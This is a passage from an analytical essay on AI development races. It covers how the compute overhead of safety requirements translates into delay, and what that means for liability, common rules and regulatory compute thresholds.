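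Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know about capabilities. In the example with e = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 60% to about 67%. Later work mostly contradicts this. According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), a model by Emery-Xu and others shows that revealing capabilities usually reduces risk, except in a highly rivalrous race where cutting corners almost guarantees a win.

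*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when a lead makes a race safer. Two states learn about a technology over time, and each decides whether to use it now or wait. A state can use the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker one that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and both get −1 if there is a disaster. Since e is less than 1, losing is better than a disaster. A state that fully masters the technology can use it without risk, so a state can make its use safer by waiting or by accepting a weaker version.

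When enmity is moderate, or the trailing state has little chance of winning, that state holds back and its rival's lead makes the race safer. When enmity is high and the trailing state is fairly capable, it gambles on technology it doesn't yet understand, and the race becomes safer if it catches up. In an experiment with human players, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who were behind chose unsafe development more often, which gives some support to the idea that falling behind encourages risk.

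Safety improvements can also increase the overall risk in the model. In one example with low enmity, the state that is behind doesn't use its most powerful version when each use carries a disaster risk of just over 17%. If safety research lowers that risk to just under 17%, the state starts using it, and the overall chance of a disaster goes up.

Jensen and colleagues include compute directly. Developers buy it at a market price and divide it between performance and safety:

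performance = B × (performance compute)^b

safety = A × (safety compute)^a ÷ performance^θ

Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a value of 4 means an 80% chance of avoiding one. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of the developers' total performance. The safety tax, θ, is defined here as how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance improves.

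Doubling both kinds of compute multiplies a developer's odds of avoiding a disaster by 2^(a − θb). With a = b = 0.5, the odds rise by 19% at θ = 0.5 and fall by 16% at θ = 1.5. For identical developers, a higher compute price therefore improves safety only if θ exceeds a/b, because it leads them to buy less compute.

This condition is related to Canale's scaling exponents. To keep safety constant when performance compute doubles, safety compute must grow by a factor of 2^(θb/a). Canale's exponent of 0.60 for adversarial training measures the same kind of growth, because pretraining compute in those experiments was proportional to model size. If 0.60 applied to safety in general, θ would be below a/b, and a higher compute price would make a disaster more likely. An exponent above 1 would reverse this. The comparison is rough, since the 0.60 comes from small spam classifiers.

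Jensen and colleagues also found that a very large subsidy to one developer can make a disaster extremely unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the subsidised developer is free to be careful. A small subsidy, however, can increase the risk. They checked these results numerically for many settings but didn't prove them.

These three models each treat safety as one quantity, so they can show how developers respond to the total cost but not whether the costs of several requirements add or multiply.

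### Models from 2026

Newer models focus more on the number of competitors and what they can observe about one another. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Adding firms shifts the industry's resources toward speed. Above a certain number of firms, all of them keep racing even though the expected value of winning is negative. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

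Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much one lab can reduce the risk of catastrophe by slowing its own research. In the main scenario, three labs each put 50% of their compute into capability research and 5% into safety, and use the rest to serve customers. Gan assumes, rather than forecasts, a 75% chance of catastrophe at that speed. If one lab cuts its capability research to the level that would be best for all three together, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of compute, and the risk falls to 57%. A rule holding all three to that level would reduce the risk to 6%. One lab acting alone therefore achieves 27% of the reduction that a common rule would bring.

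Competition doesn't always lead to a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can each advance at full speed or pause while safety research catches up. If the danger is low, both race. If it is high, only restraint is stable, because a disaster would end both firms' profits. At levels in between, either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that starts racing can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

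*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also considers trust between firms. If each firm thinks its rival may never stop, both can race until disaster strikes, even though each would prefer to stop if the other did. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes how firms may also hold back to learn from a rival's experience, in which case competition can cause too little deployment instead of too much.

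### Converting overhead into delay

These models measure the cost of restraint in time or competitive position, whereas safety requirements have overhead factors. If the effective compute available to a developer grows g-fold each year, the developer can make up for an overhead factor of m by waiting

ln m / ln g years.

Effective compute includes both the amount of hardware and the efficiency of training methods. Current estimates of g are hard to find. Gan assumes that a lab's installed compute doubles every six months, which is fourfold growth a year. Better training methods would make g higher, so the table also shows an assumed value of 10.

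| Overhead factor | Source of the factor | Delay at g = 4 | Delay at g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.16 | Forecast for fine-tuning only, costs add | 1.3 months | 0.8 months |
| 1.5 | Forecast for fine-tuning only, costs multiply | 3.5 months | 2.1 months |
| 2.0 | Five requirements at 20%, costs add | 6.0 months | 3.6 months |
| 2.49 | Five requirements at 20%, costs multiply | 7.9 months | 4.8 months |
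| 14 | Forecast for all of pretraining, costs add | 23 months | 14 months |
| 84 | Forecast for all of pretraining, costs multiply | 38 months | 23 months |

At g = 10, each 20% requirement adds the same delay of 29 days if costs multiply, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The last requirement still adds the most compute cost, which matters to a developer who worries mainly about money, but all five matter equally to one who worries about time. If costs add, the first requirement also adds 29 days, but the fifth adds only 17. The total delay is 144 days if costs multiply and 110 if they add.

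A constant overhead puts the developer a fixed time behind, and the gap widens only if the overhead grows with model size. The formula probably overstates the delay for a developer who adds a requirement partway through a race, because capability already gained isn't lost. In Gan's model, halving the research share delays the end of the race by 4.1 months, while the formula gives six months at g = 4. The forecasts also include monitoring, which uses compute after training and needn't delay a release. But the estimated pretraining delays are probably too short, because private training may lose capability that no amount of compute can restore.

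We can also reverse the formula to find the largest overhead that a lead of L years can cover, which is a factor of g^L. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated that the best model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. That lead would cover an overhead of 1.4× at g = 4 or 1.8× at g = 10. It would therefore cover the forecast overhead of 1.16× at either growth rate, but would cover 1.5× only at the faster one.

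*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as writing that the top American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A lead of 6 to 12 months would cover between 2× and 4× at g = 4, or between 3.2× and 10× at g = 10. Neither range reaches the pretraining forecasts of 14× and 84×. If two developers are level, one that needs even 1.16× the compute would fall behind.

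### What developers have accepted so far

Anthropic accepted a delay longer than some of those in the table. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. He said no safety incident had prompted the decision. By the conversion above, six weeks corresponds to an overhead of about 1.17× at g = 4 or 1.30× at g = 10. Smaller-scale research continued, so the effective overhead for Anthropic may have been lower.

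Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, which reduces its revenue but not its training compute. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for capabilities research. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days far too short.

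The six-week training delay seems to affect the whole field much less than it affects Anthropic. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's wider view that reaching very low risk would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China. Both points fit Gan's finding that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule.

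Repeated waits have a larger effect. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait, the shortest that Amodei proposes for legislation, by 126 days. The delays are fairly small because research continues with the best model already in use.

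There is less evidence on how developers respond to compute overhead. Anthropic's work to cut its classifier overhead from about 24% to about 1%, and Google's choice of low-compute probes for Gemini, suggest that an overhead of 24% matters to both companies. Developers seem slow to follow VaultGemma with larger differentially private models, though its loss of capability may have discouraged them as much as the extra compute did.

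Developers also disclose too little for researchers to test properly whether they cut safety work when competition increases. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks but doesn't give a figure. The 5% safety share in Gan's model is an assumption. Researchers would need several years of figures from several companies, all using the same definition of safety compute.

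### When safety pays for itself

A safety requirement can also bring in money. Anthropic's stated strategy is a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety as well as capability. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, this corresponds to a low or negative θ. Their example is the self-driving car, which few people would buy if it weren't safe.

Customers will probably pay more readily for requirements that protect them than for those that mostly protect other people. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on patient records has a direct interest in privacy, and a business that uses AI agents wants them to resist manipulation. But a filter that blocks help with biological weapons mostly protects people who aren't customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a market failure, because companies don't bear the full cost of harm to third parties.

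Liability can make companies bear more of the cost of the harm they cause. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion and a safety requirement adds 20%, or $200 million. The requirement pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a $10 billion court judgment by two percentage points. If four other requirements have already raised the cost by 20% each, compounding, the same requirement adds about $415 million and has to lower that chance by more than four points. Liability is a weaker incentive when harm is spread thinly across many people, appears years later or is hard to trace to one company.

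Several safety methods also add so little compute that competition should hardly affect their adoption. Alignment pretraining, for instance, gave most of its benefit with about 0.2% more training compute, plus the compute for writing the documents. At g = 10, a 1% overhead causes a delay of less than two days. The race models are much more relevant to private pretraining or very large-scale adversarial training.

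### Requirements that apply to everyone

If a rule imposes the same overhead on every developer, all are delayed equally and nobody loses a lead, which relieves the pressure to give up safety to keep pace. In Gan's model, only differences in arrival dates affect who wins the commercial prize, so equal delays leave each lab's chances unchanged. UChicago News reports that this may be why some companies call for regulation that would restrict them.

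A domestic rule still has to allow for foreign rivals. If American developers are six months ahead of Chinese ones, a common overhead of more than 2× at g = 4, or 3.2× at g = 10, would use up the lead. The forecast overhead is within these limits for fine-tuning but exceeds them for pretraining.

The rule also has to limit capability research, because developers can offset a requirement on safety spending alone by moving faster. Gan modeled a requirement that every lab spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%. The labs responded by raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their compute, leaving none for customers, and the chance of catastrophe fell only from 75% to 54%. With the same safety share and a common limit on research, it fell to 4%. The model probably exaggerates the labs' response, because it gives them no income from serving customers during the race.

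By Gan's analysis, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence has this weakness. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it in September 2026, agreeing to internal safety controls, a team to check them, outside auditors and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but finds little evidence about how well these measures work in the long run.

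Compounding makes a common rule harder to enforce. If five requirements each add 20%, a developer who secretly drops one saves 41% of the compute needed with no requirements, instead of 20%. To deter this, auditors would have to be more likely to catch violations, or the penalty would have to be larger. Some requirements may also be hard to check. An outsider can test whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests, but can't easily tell from the finished model whether its developer added enough noise during training to protect privacy.

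Developers could lower their costs by sharing safety work. If three developers used the same adversarial tests, each could pay a third of the cost of creating them. Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the threat of antitrust action may deter companies from such cooperation even when it is clearly beneficial. Regulators could reduce that threat by distinguishing safety agreements from agreements on prices or output.

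### Counting safety compute toward regulatory thresholds

Some rules apply only to models that took more than a certain amount of compute to develop. A US export-control framework from 2025, for example, set its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOPs. If safety compute counts toward the threshold, a developer can cross it by adding safety measures. A training run of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs is below the threshold, but a 1.5× safety overhead brings it to 1.2 × 10²⁶, and the developer then faces extra obligations as well as the overhead.

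The audited exemption that Casper and colleagues propose for pure risk reduction would avoid this. Their examples of such work are removing child abuse material from training data, training a model to refuse criminal requests, and testing for national security risks. They acknowledge that many activities don't fit neatly into one category, and that developers may engage in "safetywashing", or presenting capability work as safety work.

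When requirements compound, the amount of compute to exclude can also depend on the order in which they are counted. Suppose ordinary training takes 6 × 10²⁵ FLOPs and two requirements each multiply that by 1.5, for a total of 1.35 × 10²⁶. Only one requirement qualifies for exclusion, perhaps because the other also makes the product more useful. If the auditor treats the excluded requirement as the first one added, the auditor subtracts 3 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, and the remaining 1.05 × 10²⁶ is over the threshold. If the auditor treats it as the last one added, the auditor subtracts 4.5 × 10²⁵, and the remaining 9 × 10²⁵ is under the threshold.

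A regulator could settle this by counting only the compute the developer would have used without the excluded requirement, which gives the lower figure of 9 × 10²⁵. This removes the penalty for adding that requirement, but the developer would have to estimate the compute for a training run that never happened. Small test runs with and without the requirement could support the estimate, if the overhead factor stays about the same at full size.

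Private pretraining would be the hardest case. At VaultGemma's factor of 26.5, a private run of 10²⁶ FLOPs would correspond to an ordinary run of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, and the private model would probably still be less capable. Counting all the compute would greatly overstate what the model can do. But the extra compute comes almost entirely from training on more text, which also teaches the model, so a developer would struggle to show that the extra compute only reduced risk. A regulator could handle such models better by testing their capabilities directly.
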